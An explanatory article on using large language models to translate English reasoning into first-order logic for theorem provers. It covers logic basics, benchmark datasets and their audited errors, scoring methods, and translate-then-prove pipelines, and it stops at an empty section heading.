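# Language-model translation of natural-language reasoning into first-order logic

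## First-order logic and what it means to translate into it

First-order logic is a formal language in which every sentence has exactly one reading and a program can check whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Ordinary English has neither property, so an argument written in English has to be translated into logic before a computer can check it. For decades, that took either a trained logician or software that accepted only narrow, stilted English. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt the translation for almost any text. Researchers call this task autoformalization. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, an October 2026 survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, lists attempts to apply it to legal reasoning and to spotting logical fallacies, among other uses.

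The attraction is that a language model only has to translate, while a theorem prover, a program that does not make deductive errors, works out what follows. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this guarantee is conditional. The prover certifies only what follows from the formulas it receives, and it has no access to the original sentences. If the translation is wrong, the prover will make valid deductions from the wrong claims.

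### One argument in two languages

Here is a short argument, lightly reworded from an example by Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*.

| English | First-order logic |
|---|---|
| Every cat is a carnivore. | ∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x)) |
| No carnivore is herbivorous. | ∀x (Carnivore(x) → ¬Herbivorous(x)) |
| Fae is a cat. | Cat(fae) |
| Therefore, Fae is not herbivorous. | ¬Herbivorous(fae) |

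The symbol fae is a name and stands for one particular thing. Cat, Carnivore and Herbivorous are predicates, which stand for properties. A predicate can also stand for a relation between two or more things, as in Passed(x, y) for "x passed y". Connectives build larger formulas out of smaller ones: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (including when both sides hold), and → for "if … then". The letter x is a variable, a placeholder that a quantifier governs. The two quantifiers are ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there is".

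Someone translating an English sentence into first-order logic has to choose where to put the parentheses, even when the English leaves the grouping open. *Classical Logic* (2000), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy." If Joe is crazy and John is unmarried, then (Married(john) ∧ Single(mary)) ∨ Crazy(joe) is true, but Married(john) ∧ (Single(mary) ∨ Crazy(joe)) is false.

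Beginners often pair a quantifier with the wrong connective. ∀ ("every") goes with → ("if"). The formula ∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x)) means that, for anything at all, if it is a cat, it is a carnivore. Since ∀ ranges over everything, the "if" is needed to set aside the things that are not cats. With ∧ ("and") in its place, the formula would mean that everything is a carnivorous cat. Skillful Reasoning's *Categorical Propositions*, a teaching page, shows how the same mistake turns "all philosophers think" into a claim about rocks and trees.

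To translate "some", use "and" rather than "if". "Some cats are dogs" becomes ∃x (Cat(x) ∧ Dog(x)), which is correctly false. An easy mistake is to write ∃x (Cat(x) → Dog(x)), which is true if anything is not a cat, because an "if" formula is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. *Logic Notes 11-4 to 11-8* (2019), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of Fido, a dog, who makes the formula true.

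The wording of an English sentence does not always show whether it fits the "every" pattern or the "some" pattern. The University of Washington's *Common Quantificational Forms*, a one-page handout, lists thirteen phrasings that can express the "every" pattern, including "Whatever is an F is a G" and "Only G's are F's". One of the thirteen, "An F is a G", is also in the list for "some".

### What a theorem prover determines

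Premises entail a conclusion when no interpretation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. An interpretation specifies a collection of things, which of them each name refers to, and which of them each predicate is true of. The argument about Fae is valid even under an interpretation in which "Cat" refers to bicycles, because entailment depends only on logical form. First-order logic also has systems of proof rules that are sound, meaning that the premises entail everything the rules derive from them, and complete, meaning that the rules can derive everything the premises entail.

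Theorem provers, of which Z3 and Prover9 are widely used examples, search for such derivations. A common method is to add the negation of the conclusion to the premises and look for a contradiction. If no interpretation makes the whole set true, the conclusion follows. A pipeline, meaning a system in which a language model translates and a prover does the inference, usually needs two such searches, one for the conclusion and one for its negation.

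That gives three useful outcomes, which *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with one story about turkeys. The premises list six types of wild turkey and add that Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types. The sixth type is Ocellated, so "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is provable and the answer is true. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" has a provable negation, so the answer is false. "Joey is a wild turkey" is neither provable nor refutable, because no premise mentions Joey, so the answer is unknown.

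"Unknown" is a possible answer only if claims that the premises don't settle are left open. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes test problems for both the open-world and the closed-world reading. A claim that can't be proved or refuted from the premises is unknown under the open-world reading. Under the closed-world reading it counts as false, so the answer would be that Joey is not a turkey.

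Two other outcomes are possible, and neither is useful. The prover may run out of time, since no program can recognise in every case that a proof does not exist. The premises may also contradict each other, in which case no interpretation makes them all true. No interpretation can then make the premises true and the conclusion false, so by the definition of entailment the premises entail every statement, including both the conclusion and its negation. A pipeline that tries to prove the conclusion first, and stops when it finds a proof, will then return "true" whatever the conclusion is.

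### Choosing a vocabulary, then writing the formula

The translation in the table above took two steps, although it looks like one. Someone first chose the predicates Cat, Carnivore and Herbivorous and the name fae, then used them to write the formulas. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) separated these steps so they could test each one. They call choosing the vocabulary "ontology extraction" and writing the formulas "logical translation".

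The 2026 survey by Brunello and colleagues spells out what the first step has to produce. Their ontology has three parts:

- The signature is the list of symbols, with the number of things each predicate applies to. For "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B", it contains the names A and B, the one-place predicates Cube and Tet, and the two-place predicate LeftOf.
- The labelling gives each symbol its intended meaning in words, such as "x is a cube" for Cube.
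- The background theory is a set of formulas that hold throughout the subject, for instance that nothing is both a cube and a tetrahedron. It may be empty.

A labelling is needed even when the symbols are English words, because the prover ignores the words. Renaming the predicates P₁, P₂ and R leaves the formula logically the same, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about. Strictly speaking, without a labelling there is no fact about whether Cube(A) is a correct translation of anything. The background theory matters when a prover has to reason with the translation. A person who reads that A is a cube can infer that it is not a tetrahedron, but a prover needs the premise that no cube is a tetrahedron.

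One sentence rarely dictates one vocabulary. For "Every student passed some exam", the survey offers three formulas:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

All three translations are defensible. The predicate Passed treats exams as objects, so a later premise can state that Maria passed the chemistry exam. PassedSomeExam combines the exam and the passing into one property of the student, so it can't record which exam it was. Only the version with Grade and Sufficient can express grades, but it needs a longer formula and a three-place predicate.

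The choice also changes what a prover can infer. Add the premise that Maria is a student. From the formula with Passed, it follows that at least one exam exists. From the formula with PassedSomeExam it does not follow, because to the prover that predicate is one unbroken symbol with no exam inside it. Nor will a prover find the two formulas equivalent, unless someone adds a background premise that defines PassedSomeExam in terms of Exam and Passed. So when two translations of a sentence differ, the translators may have disagreed about its logic, or they may have agreed about the logic and picked different words. (The sentence can also mean that there was a single exam which every student passed. That ambiguity survives even when the vocabulary is fixed.)

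The best vocabulary depends on the rest of the text, so a translator who works one sentence at a time cannot know which to choose. For example, the predicate PassedSomeExam is adequate if nothing else in the document mentions exams, but not if the next page discusses grades.

### Where the test sentences come from

Six datasets recur in research on this kind of translation. In three of them the formula came after the English or together with it.

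For FOLIO, students and researchers trained in logic wrote 487 short stories with 1,430 conclusions, then wrote formulas for every sentence. They based some stories on topics from random Wikipedia pages and others on templates of chained syllogisms. The whole effort took 980 hours. A prover checked that the formulas gave the intended answers, but later audits found faulty formulas. The Grade Grinder Corpus is a collection of student homework. *Student Translations of Natural Language into Logic* (Barker-Plummer, Cox and Dale, 2011) describes over 4.5 million translations of 275 sentences by 55,000 students, which an online tool had graded automatically. People find the task hard too, and more than 604,000 of these translations, about 13%, were wrong.

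For *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023) built the MALLS dataset by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 to write both the sentences and their formulas. They banned phrases that had already appeared too often and discarded formulas that did not parse. The May 2023 version had 34,000 pairs and the published one about 28,000. Apart from a crude check for shared words, they did not verify that the formulas matched the sentences. They advised using MALLS to train models and another dataset to evaluate those models.

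In the other three datasets, the logic was written before the English. Tafjord and colleagues generated small logic programs for ProofWriter and turned them into English with fixed patterns, producing sentences like "If someone is blue then they are kind." For ProntoQA, Saparov and He used a program that generates a chain of three to ten concepts (cat, carnivore, mammal and so on), walks up the chain to make a proof, and puts each step into English with a simple grammar. Every ProntoQA problem needs only one rule of inference, applied repeatedly. For the more elaborate ProverQA, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, used Prover9 to build a tree of inferences backwards from the conclusion, then had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, word each formula to fit a background story. ProverQA has 1,500 problems that take one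 to nine steps.

Building a dataset from the logic makes its answers reliable, but it also makes the sentences easier to translate than ordinary text. This is especially true of ProofWriter and ProntoQA, which generate sentences from formulas using fixed patterns that are easy to reverse. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that a model can translate a newspaper column.

### Two ways to score a translation

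Equivalence accuracy is the share of sentences whose translation a prover finds logically equivalent to the reference formula, which the dataset gives as correct. Two formulas are equivalent if no interpretation makes one true and the other false, and the prover checks this with the usual search for a contradiction. A translation can therefore be written differently from the reference and still count as correct. For "Tom likes every cat that is red", the formulas ∀x ((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → like(Tom, x)) and ∀x (¬(cat(x) ∧ red(x)) ∨ like(Tom, x)) are equivalent.

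Equivalence accuracy works only if both formulas use the same symbols, so researchers normally give the model the vocabulary. It therefore measures only logical translation. According to the survey by Brunello and colleagues, nobody has yet directly evaluated the quality of the vocabulary a model chooses.

Answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the prover, given the translated premises and conclusion, returns the right answer (true, false or unknown). Schoelkopf and colleagues introduced it with FOLIO as "execution accuracy". It needs no reference formulas and allows any vocabulary, so it covers both halves of the task at once. But a story with one mistranslated sentence can score zero, just like a story with every sentence mistranslated, as Brunello and colleagues noted in their 2025 paper.

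The opposite failure, a right answer from a wrong translation, is harder to notice. Suppose the beginner's mistake turns the opening premise of the argument about Fae into ∀x (Cat(x) ∧ Carnivore(x)), which means that everything is a carnivorous cat. Fae is then a carnivore, and since no carnivore is herbivorous, the prover correctly returns "true". The error would show only if someone asked about another animal. A wrong translation is even more likely to give the right answer when that answer is "unknown", because breaking the chain of inference will often leave the conclusion unprovable.

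Singh and colleagues assembled 950 formal encodings produced by language models, and 260 of them led to the same verdict as the reference but were not equivalent to it. In their simplest example, "greater than" has become "less than", which doesn't change whether the requirements can all be true at once.

If translated premises contradict each other, a prover can prove anything from them. In the experiments of *Prove What You Can* (2026), a prover changed the answers to 378 problems, and 52 of the changes were wrong. In 41 of those 52, the translated premises were contradictory and the prover returned "true". Another 28 changes also rested on contradictory premises but scored as correct because the right answer happened to be "true". One recurring cause was "either … or", which means exactly one of the two in ProverQA but was translated as an "or" that allows both. On ProverQA, refusing to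 answer from contradictory premises would have made the prover's changes more reliable but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how useful it is to translate reasoning into first-order logic with language models. Some hold that current models already translate well, and that earlier studies reported poor scores because their reference formulas were faulty and their tests mixed vocabulary choice with logical translation. Others argue that a language model reasons more reliably when it passes its formulas to a theorem prover than when it works through the problem itself. A third group argues that models now reason well enough in ordinary language that the formal step adds little, and that this step can reduce accuracy when the translation loses meaning.

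## The case that models already translate well

Researchers who think models already translate well blame the low scores on the tests. A correct translation can lose marks when it is compared with a faulty reference formula, and some of the scoring methods made little logical sense. Brunello and colleagues at the University of Udine in Italy have done most of the work behind this view, including its main benchmark and an audit of the older datasets.

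### Two scores for one model

The dispute began with conflicting scores for GPT-4. The FOLIO paper reported an accuracy of about 52% with no worked examples in the prompt and 62% with a few. In the May 2023 preprint of the MALLS paper, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 0.80 without examples and 0.86 with five, also on sentences from FOLIO. The same model therefore seemed to get either half or four-fifths of the same kind of text right.

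The two papers measured different things. The FOLIO figure is an answer accuracy, so one mistranslated sentence can make the answer for a whole story wrong. If a story has six premises and a conclusion, a model that translates each sentence correctly 91% of the time, independently of the others, will get all seven right only 52% of the time. Answer accuracy doesn't follow translation accuracy this closely, because a wrong translation sometimes yields the right answer. Still, a score near 50% on stories is compatible with a much higher success rate on single sentences.

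The MALLS figure is for single sentences, but the "logical equivalence" (LE) score it is based on does not measure whether two formulas are logically equivalent.

### How the LE score goes wrong

Brunello and colleagues show the problem with an example close to one in the MALLS paper. The sentence is "Every country located in EU is an EU country", and the two formulas are:

- Reference: ∀x ((Country(x) ∧ InEU(x)) → EUCountry(x))
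- Model: ∀x (CountryInEU(x) → EUCountry(x))

Both are acceptable translations with different vocabularies. To compare them, Yang and colleagues first pair up the predicates. They pair EUCountry with EUCountry and InEU with CountryInEU. Country has no partner, so they pair it with a dummy that doesn't affect the model's formula. Next they ignore the quantifiers and list every combination of true and false for the three pairs, which gives eight rows. The LE score is the share of rows in which the two formulas have the same truth value.

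Here the two formulas agree in seven of eight rows, so the model scores 0.875. The remaining row describes something that is in the EU but is not a country, such as Paris. Neither formula applies to Paris, because the reference formula covers only countries and the model's covers only countries in the EU. They differ in this row only because the method pairs InEU with CountryInEU as if they meant the same thing.

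The opposite error, accepting a wrong translation, is worse. The method ignores quantifiers, so a model that reproduced the reference formula but wrote ∃ instead of ∀ would get a perfect score of 1, even though the formula with ∃ is true if anything exists that is not a country.

*Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke, 2025) adds a third case. A reference with four conditions, A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D, is true in only one of the sixteen rows of its truth table. A translation that captures only A ∧ B differs from the reference in three rows and scores 0.81. A contradiction, which is false in every row, differs in only one and scores higher, at 0.94.

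In practice the score overstates accuracy. When Brunello and colleagues computed it for four newer models on FOLIO sentences, all four scored 0.91 or 0.92, but a prover found that only 72% to 80% of their formulas were equivalent to the reference. So although the FOLIO figure probably understated how well GPT-4 translated single sentences, the MALLS figure is not good evidence that it translated them well.

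### A test with the vocabulary fixed

For their own benchmark, Brunello and colleagues gave each model a sentence and a vocabulary, with the intended meaning of every symbol, and asked for a formula. The prover Z3 checked whether that formula was equivalent to the reference formula. They used 159 sentences from the Grade Grinder homework, which describe arrangements of cubes, tetrahedra and dodecahedra, and 1,565 premises from FOLIO's training stories. All the homework sentences share one vocabulary of 18 predicates. For FOLIO, they wrote a separate vocabulary by hand for each of 339 stories. Their prompts contained no worked translations, and they ran each prompt five times.

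OpenAI's o3-mini correctly translated 94% of the homework sentences and 80% of the FOLIO premises. The other three models, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 84% or 85% on the homework and 72% to 74% on FOLIO. Brunello and colleagues regard these scores as lower bounds because they didn't try to find better prompts.

Every model did worse on FOLIO than on the homework, even though FOLIO's formulas are simpler. Only 23% of them contain three or more connectives and quantifiers, against 48% for the homework. Two quantifiers appear together in 1% of the FOLIO formulas and 18% of the homework ones. The researchers suspected that some reference formulas were wrong, so they examined the 302 FOLIO premises that both OpenAI models had failed in all five runs. The reference was wrong for 93 of them. For "Some musicians love music", FOLIO has ∃x (Musician(x) →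 Love(x, music)), which makes the beginner's mistake of pairing "some" with "if". For "Each building is tall", it has a formula meaning that no building is tall.

Other reference formulas were incomplete. FOLIO's formula for "In 2016, a new television series named Westworld debuted on HBO" includes only the fact that Westworld debuted in 2016. The o3-mini model's translation was marked wrong because it also included the fact that Westworld is a television series.

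The 93 bad references explain only part of the gap. If o3-mini was right in all 93 cases, its FOLIO score would rise from 80% to about 86%, still well short of 94%. Both models also failed every time on another 209 premises, or 13% of the total, whose references the researchers did not count as wrong. The researchers did not search for faulty references among the other premises, so the true number of errors in the dataset is higher than 93.

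### Could the models have memorised the answers?

FOLIO is public, so a model might have seen its formulas in training. Brunello and colleagues designed two further tasks with this in mind. In the selection task, a model sees a sentence and up to nine formulas and picks the one closest in meaning. One formula is the reference, and the others are copies of it with a single change, such as a different connective, a switched quantifier or an extra negation.

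The ranking task uses seven formulas: the reference, an equivalent formula written differently, three altered copies, and the negation of the reference written in two ways. A model passes if it puts the two correct formulas at the top and the two negations at the bottom. A random ranking has a 1 in 210 chance of passing.

| Model | Selection, homework | Selection, FOLIO | Ranking, homework | Ranking, FOLIO |
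|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98% | 94% | 57% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 92% | 46% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 89% | 32% | 44% |

A model that remembered the reference formula could pick it out in the selection task, so this task protects less against memorisation than it appears to. Ranking is a better test because a model must also recognise a correct formula that is new to it. The ranking evidence is strong for o3-mini and mixed for the other models.

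Some of the low ranking scores may be due to the marking, though. For example, the negation of "Tom likes every cat that is red" means that there is a red cat Tom doesn't like, while one possible altered copy means that Tom likes no red cats. A reader could reasonably say that the altered copy is further from the original than the negation is, but a model that ranked the altered copy last would be marked wrong.

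There are two other reasons to doubt that memory explains the results. First, o3-mini did best on the homework files, which have never been public, although the exercises come from a published textbook. Second, Brunello and colleagues also gave the selection task to embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. These models picked the right homework formula only 46% to 55% of the time. They should have done better if the correct formula could be spotted by its surface resemblance to the sentence.

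### Mistakes in the answer key

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) set out to count the faulty references. Two reviewers with mathematical training covered the 275 items of FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 items of the MALLS test set, which people had supposedly checked already. Each reviewed half and then checked the other's half. They initially disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items about whether the original formula was correct, and settled these cases by discussion.

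They found wrong formulas in 117 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 MALLS items (42%). They found none in a control set of 213 homework items, whose formulas the course's grading software had validated.

In FOLIO, 29 of the 117 faulty items were not proper formulas because they had unmatched parentheses, misspelt symbols or variables that no quantifier governed. The other 88 were well formed but had the wrong meaning, for instance because a quantifier covered the wrong part of the formula or because the formula left out something the sentence stated. In MALLS, 39 of the 42 errors were of this second kind. For "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", the MALLS formula reverses the condition and means that every relaxing vacation includes scenery and activities. The errors arose partly because the instructions for the human check allowed either quantifier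 when a sentence had no explicit "every" or "some".

The 42.5% error rate is per item, not per sentence. Of the 275 FOLIO items, 73 are stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if it contains any mistake. The other 202 are single conclusions, so there are about 640 sentences in all. If each faulty story contained exactly one bad sentence, about 18% of the sentences would be wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because the one story that Brunello and colleagues print in full has mistakes in several premises.

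They then tested three models twice, first with the original vocabulary and reference formulas and then with the corrected ones. The strongest of the three was Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download. The table gives equivalence accuracy in percent. "Clear" scores exclude sentences with more than one defensible reading, which are common in both datasets.

| Model | FOLIO original | FOLIO corrected | FOLIO corrected, clear | MALLS original | MALLS corrected | MALLS corrected, clear |
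|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 52.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

Every model gains at least 11 points from the corrections, and the best model gains the most, as one would expect if a good translator had been losing marks for correct answers. The faulty references had also obscured the difference between the models. On FOLIO, Gemma 4's lead over GPT-4o-mini grows from 2.5 points to 12.7.

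The FOLIO scores in the table again count each story as one item. If errors in different sentences were independent, getting 74.2% of stories right would mean getting roughly 86% of sentences right. For MALLS, the "clear" column covers only 49 sentences, so each sentence changes the score by about two percentage points.

The gains are harder to interpret because the models received corrected vocabularies in the second round, as well as being marked against corrected formulas. The reviewers had fixed symbols that a story used inconsistently and split up overloaded predicates such as WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents. Some of Gemma 4's 23 extra points may therefore have come from the better vocabulary rather than fairer marking, and the audit does not separate the two effects.

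The control set is useful here because its reference formulas needed no correction. Brunello and colleagues' figures imply that Gemma 4 translated about 83% of the set's sentences correctly, Qwen3-30B-A3B 81% and GPT-4o-mini 79%. So even when the reference formulas are right, these models mistranslate roughly one sentence in five or six.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which would presumably do better. The newest model they tested was Gemma 4, which the Udine group could run on a single server of its own.

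### How people compare

Trained people wrote the FOLIO formulas, so the audit also measures how well humans translate. Their formulas were right in 57.5% of the validation items. All three models did better than that when scored against Brunello and colleagues' corrected references, and Gemma 4 beat the humans by almost 17 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who had to choose their own vocabulary and who lost 29 items to slips such as missing parentheses. Without those slips, they would have been right in 68% of items, better than GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 but worse than Gemma 4.

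GPT-4 wrote the MALLS pairs, so the audit is also evidence in the old dispute about that model. Only 58 of the 100 formulas were correct, even after a human check.

There is far more data on students. Brunello, Ferrarese and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLMs Capabilities at Natural Language to Logic Translation*, analysed 14.5 million first attempts by students to translate 208 homework sentences and found that 86% were correct. Accuracy was 95% on the easiest group of sentences and 47% on the hardest, which contains only two. Students also make mistakes in propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox (2012), in *Using edit distance to analyse errors*, report that about 12% of 2.3 million such translations were wrong.

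On the same 208 sentences, two small models from 2024 did about as well as the students. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got 87.5% right and Google's Gemma 2 9B got 88%. But the models and the students differed in which kinds of sentences they got wrong. On a group of 29 fairly hard sentences, each model got 27 right, while the students' success rate was 62%. On sentences containing "at least", the students were right 75% of the time, Llama 30% and Gemma 20%.

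The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. All of Llama's failures, and all but three of Gemma's, were syntax errors, which a simple parser could catch. Only three of Gemma's 208 formulas were well formed but had the wrong meaning. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for optimists, although the test used short sentences about blocks and the prompt listed the full vocabulary.

### What a supplied vocabulary gives away

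In every test above that compares models by equivalence, the researchers supplied the vocabulary. Equivalence checks need shared symbols, and Brunello and colleagues also point out that in many fields experts can write a vocabulary once and reuse it. An engineering firm that checks thousands of specifications for the same machine could reasonably do that.

But a vocabulary is also a hint about the formula's logical structure. If the list for "Every student passed some exam" contains Student, Exam and the two-place predicate Passed, the translator can tell that the formula has to mention exams and will need a second quantifier. If the list contains only Student and PassedSomeExam, one quantifier is enough. In both cases, whoever wrote the list has already done part of the translation. The hint is especially strong in the audit's MALLS test, where each sentence comes with its own vocabulary,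 extracted from its reference formula.

Vossel and colleagues measured how much difference the list makes. They trained several models on about 36,000 sentence–formula pairs from MALLS and a similar dataset called Willow, then tested them on 9,990 more. Their best model was Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google. They gave it different amounts of help:

| Help with the predicates | Equivalence accuracy |
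|---|---|
| The exact list from the reference formula | 70.3% |
| That list plus predicates from five other formulas | 69.1% |
| None | 38.8% |
| A list that a model had predicted from the sentence | 28.3% |

Irrelevant predicates in the list had almost no effect on accuracy, which is useful for anyone who already has a large general vocabulary. Without a list, accuracy dropped by more than 30 points. Asking a model to predict the list first lowered accuracy further, because mistakes in the predicted list carried over into the translation.

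Vossel and colleagues conclude that finding the predicates is the main bottleneck and that models handle logical structure well. The first claim needs qualifying because the test set has tens of thousands of distinct predicates, many of which could easily have had another name. A model that wrote Automobile where the reference had Car would fail. When the researchers treated similarly spelt names as the same, accuracy without a list of predicates rose from 38.8% to 54.8%. Matching by spelling misses synonyms, so some of the remaining failures may also be good translations. The experiment shows that models rarely guess the dataset's vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how often they choose bad predicates.

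The scores are also hard to compare with those of general-purpose models. The abstract contrasts Flan-T5-XXL's 70% with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but neither of those had a predicate list. They scored about 18% each when given a few examples, which is fairer to compare with the 38.8% Flan-T5-XXL scored without the list. Even this comparison favors Flan-T5-XXL, which had learned the two datasets' naming habits from thousands of examples. Vossel and colleagues also used the uncorrected MALLS formulas, so errors in the reference answers lowered all of these models' scores.

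The optimists therefore have good evidence about logical translation. Given a good vocabulary and correct references, even models behind the frontier translate roughly 80% to 95% of single sentences correctly. The optimists have very little evidence either way about vocabulary choice. According to the survey by Brunello and colleagues, researchers judge a vocabulary only indirectly, by taking a correct formula as a sign that its symbols were adequate. That inference is weak for longer texts, because every formula can be a fair translation of its own sentence while the predicates fail to match from one sentence to the next, which would leave a prover unable to connect them.

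Measuring answer accuracy does detect that kind of failure. Vossel and colleagues measured it for one of their smaller trained models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on arguments from FOLIO. The model's translations led to the right answer for 39.7% of the conclusions, while guessing among "true", "false" and "unknown" would get about a third right. Researchers have since tested much stronger models in the same way as part of complete pipelines.

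## The case for translating first and letting a prover reason

People who favour pipelines base their case on the fact that a theorem prover never takes an invalid step. If a language model only translates and a prover does all the reasoning, every mistake must be in the translation, which anyone who reads logic can check against the original text. A model that reasons in words can go wrong at any step, and its final answer sometimes doesn't follow from the steps it wrote.

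In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) argued for combining a language model, which copes well with loose English but makes deductive errors, with a prover, which makes no such errors but can't read English. They also expected translation to stay about equally hard as proofs got longer, because the meaning of each sentence doesn't depend on the number of steps in the proof. On ProofWriter, they compared their pipeline with step-by-step prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning in words before answering. The pipeline's lead grew from 7.1% on problems that needed no inference to 39.4% on those that needed up to five steps.

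*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides reasoning into parsing the problem, planning a route to the answer and carrying out the plan. Step-by-step prompting leaves all three to the language model. In an earlier technique, the model writes a Python program and the computer runs it, which prevents arithmetic errors but still leaves the planning to the model. A prover needs only the premises and the question to plan the route itself, and it can also print the proof.

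Letting a prover do the reasoning depends on a correct translation. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) also built a translate-then-prove pipeline, *LINC*, but they worried from the start that translating a problem might be no easier than solving it in words.

### One problem, from prompt to answer

Pan and colleagues print a FOLIO-style problem and GPT-4's translation of it. Some of the English is reworded here. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if".

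| English | GPT-4's formula |
|---|---|
| "Stranger Things" is a popular Netflix show. | NetflixShow(strangerThings) ∧ Popular(strangerThings) |
| Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show. | ∀x ((NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x)) → BingeWatch(karen, x)) |
| If and only if Karen binge-watches a Netflix show, she will download it. | ∀x ((NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x)) ↔ Download(karen, x)) |
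| "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that Karen does not download. | NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror) |
| Karen shares every Netflix show she binge-watches with Lisa. | ∀x ((NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x)) → Share(karen, x, lisa)) |
| To decide: "Black Mirror" is popular. | Popular(blackMirror) |

The prompt lists the logical symbols GPT-4 may use and includes a couple of solved examples. GPT-4 must give the predicates first, then the premises, then the conclusion, so it both chooses the vocabulary and writes the formulas. It must also write the English next to each formula, which helps it keep the two aligned and lets a human reader check the translation.

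The formulas then go to Prover9, which first has to parse them. If it can't, the pipeline sends the faulty formulas back to the model with the error message and examples of common mistakes and their fixes. The model tries again until the formulas run or it reaches a limit on attempts. In another problem, GPT-4 wrote the faulty formula Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9, where no quantifier binds y.

Prover9 runs the formulas for the Netflix problem without error. It can't prove that "Black Mirror" is popular, but it can prove that it isn't. If the show were popular, Karen would binge-watch it and therefore download it, which contradicts the fourth premise. The pipeline therefore correctly answers "false".

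The third formula is wrong, however. It means that Karen downloads something exactly when it is a Netflix show that she binge-watches, so she never downloads anything else. The English sentence is only about Netflix shows. If the story also mentioned a podcast that Karen had downloaded, the prover would derive that the podcast was a Netflix show.

A pipeline can therefore fail in two ways. The formulas may not parse or run, which produces an error message. Retrying helps in this case because the message can be sent back to the model. The formulas may also run but mean something different from the text, which produces no error message. As Pan and colleagues point out, a valid formula may still misrepresent the problem.

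### Three pipelines from 2023

Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC all appeared between May and October 2023, and most later work builds on them. All three measured answer accuracy but not equivalence accuracy.

Logic-LM uses a different formal language for each kind of problem. It translates FOLIO problems into first-order logic for Prover9 and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, into input for Z3. It writes ProofWriter and ProntoQA problems in a simpler language of facts and rules, and puzzles about the order of objects as numerical constraints. SatLM uses Z3 for everything, and its model writes the formulas as Python code with the English in comments. LINC translates each problem ten times, runs Prover9 on every version, discards those that don't parse and takes a majority vote among the remaining answers.

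| Pipeline and model | Dataset | Step by step (%) | Pipeline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | ProntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| | ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| | FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| | Ordering puzzles | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| | LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | ProofWriter | 80.1 | 99.7 |
| | Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 40.8 | 68.3 |
| | LSAT | 23.5 | 35.0 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | about 72 | 98.3 |
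| | FOLIO | 75.3 | 72.5 |

The pipelines usually score higher, with the largest gains on ProofWriter, whose sentences are easy to translate. But the gains are smaller than they appear in the abstracts. Logic-LM reports an 18.4% improvement over step-by-step prompting, which is an average of relative gains across three models and five datasets. The average gain is about 7 percentage points.

Logic-LM's FOLIO score also includes answers from step-by-step prompting, the method it is compared against. The pipeline used those answers for the fifth of problems where GPT-4's translation didn't run. The prover alone answered about 64% of all the problems correctly, fewer than step-by-step prompting did. In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin (2025) later reran Logic-LM without this fallback, counting any translation that failed to run as a wrong answer. Logic-LM then scored 62% on FOLIO with OpenAI's GPT-4o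 and 55% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while step-by-step prompting scored 72% and 75%.

Two control experiments suggest that when the pipelines did better, most of the gain came from the prover. Ye and colleagues had the model write a formal version of each problem and then solve it in words. On word problems that require systems of equations, this raised accuracy from 46.5% to 54.5%, while giving the same formal version to Z3 instead raised it to 69.4%. Olausson and colleagues had models write out the formulas and then judge the conclusion themselves, which worked no better than answering directly.

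### How the two methods fail

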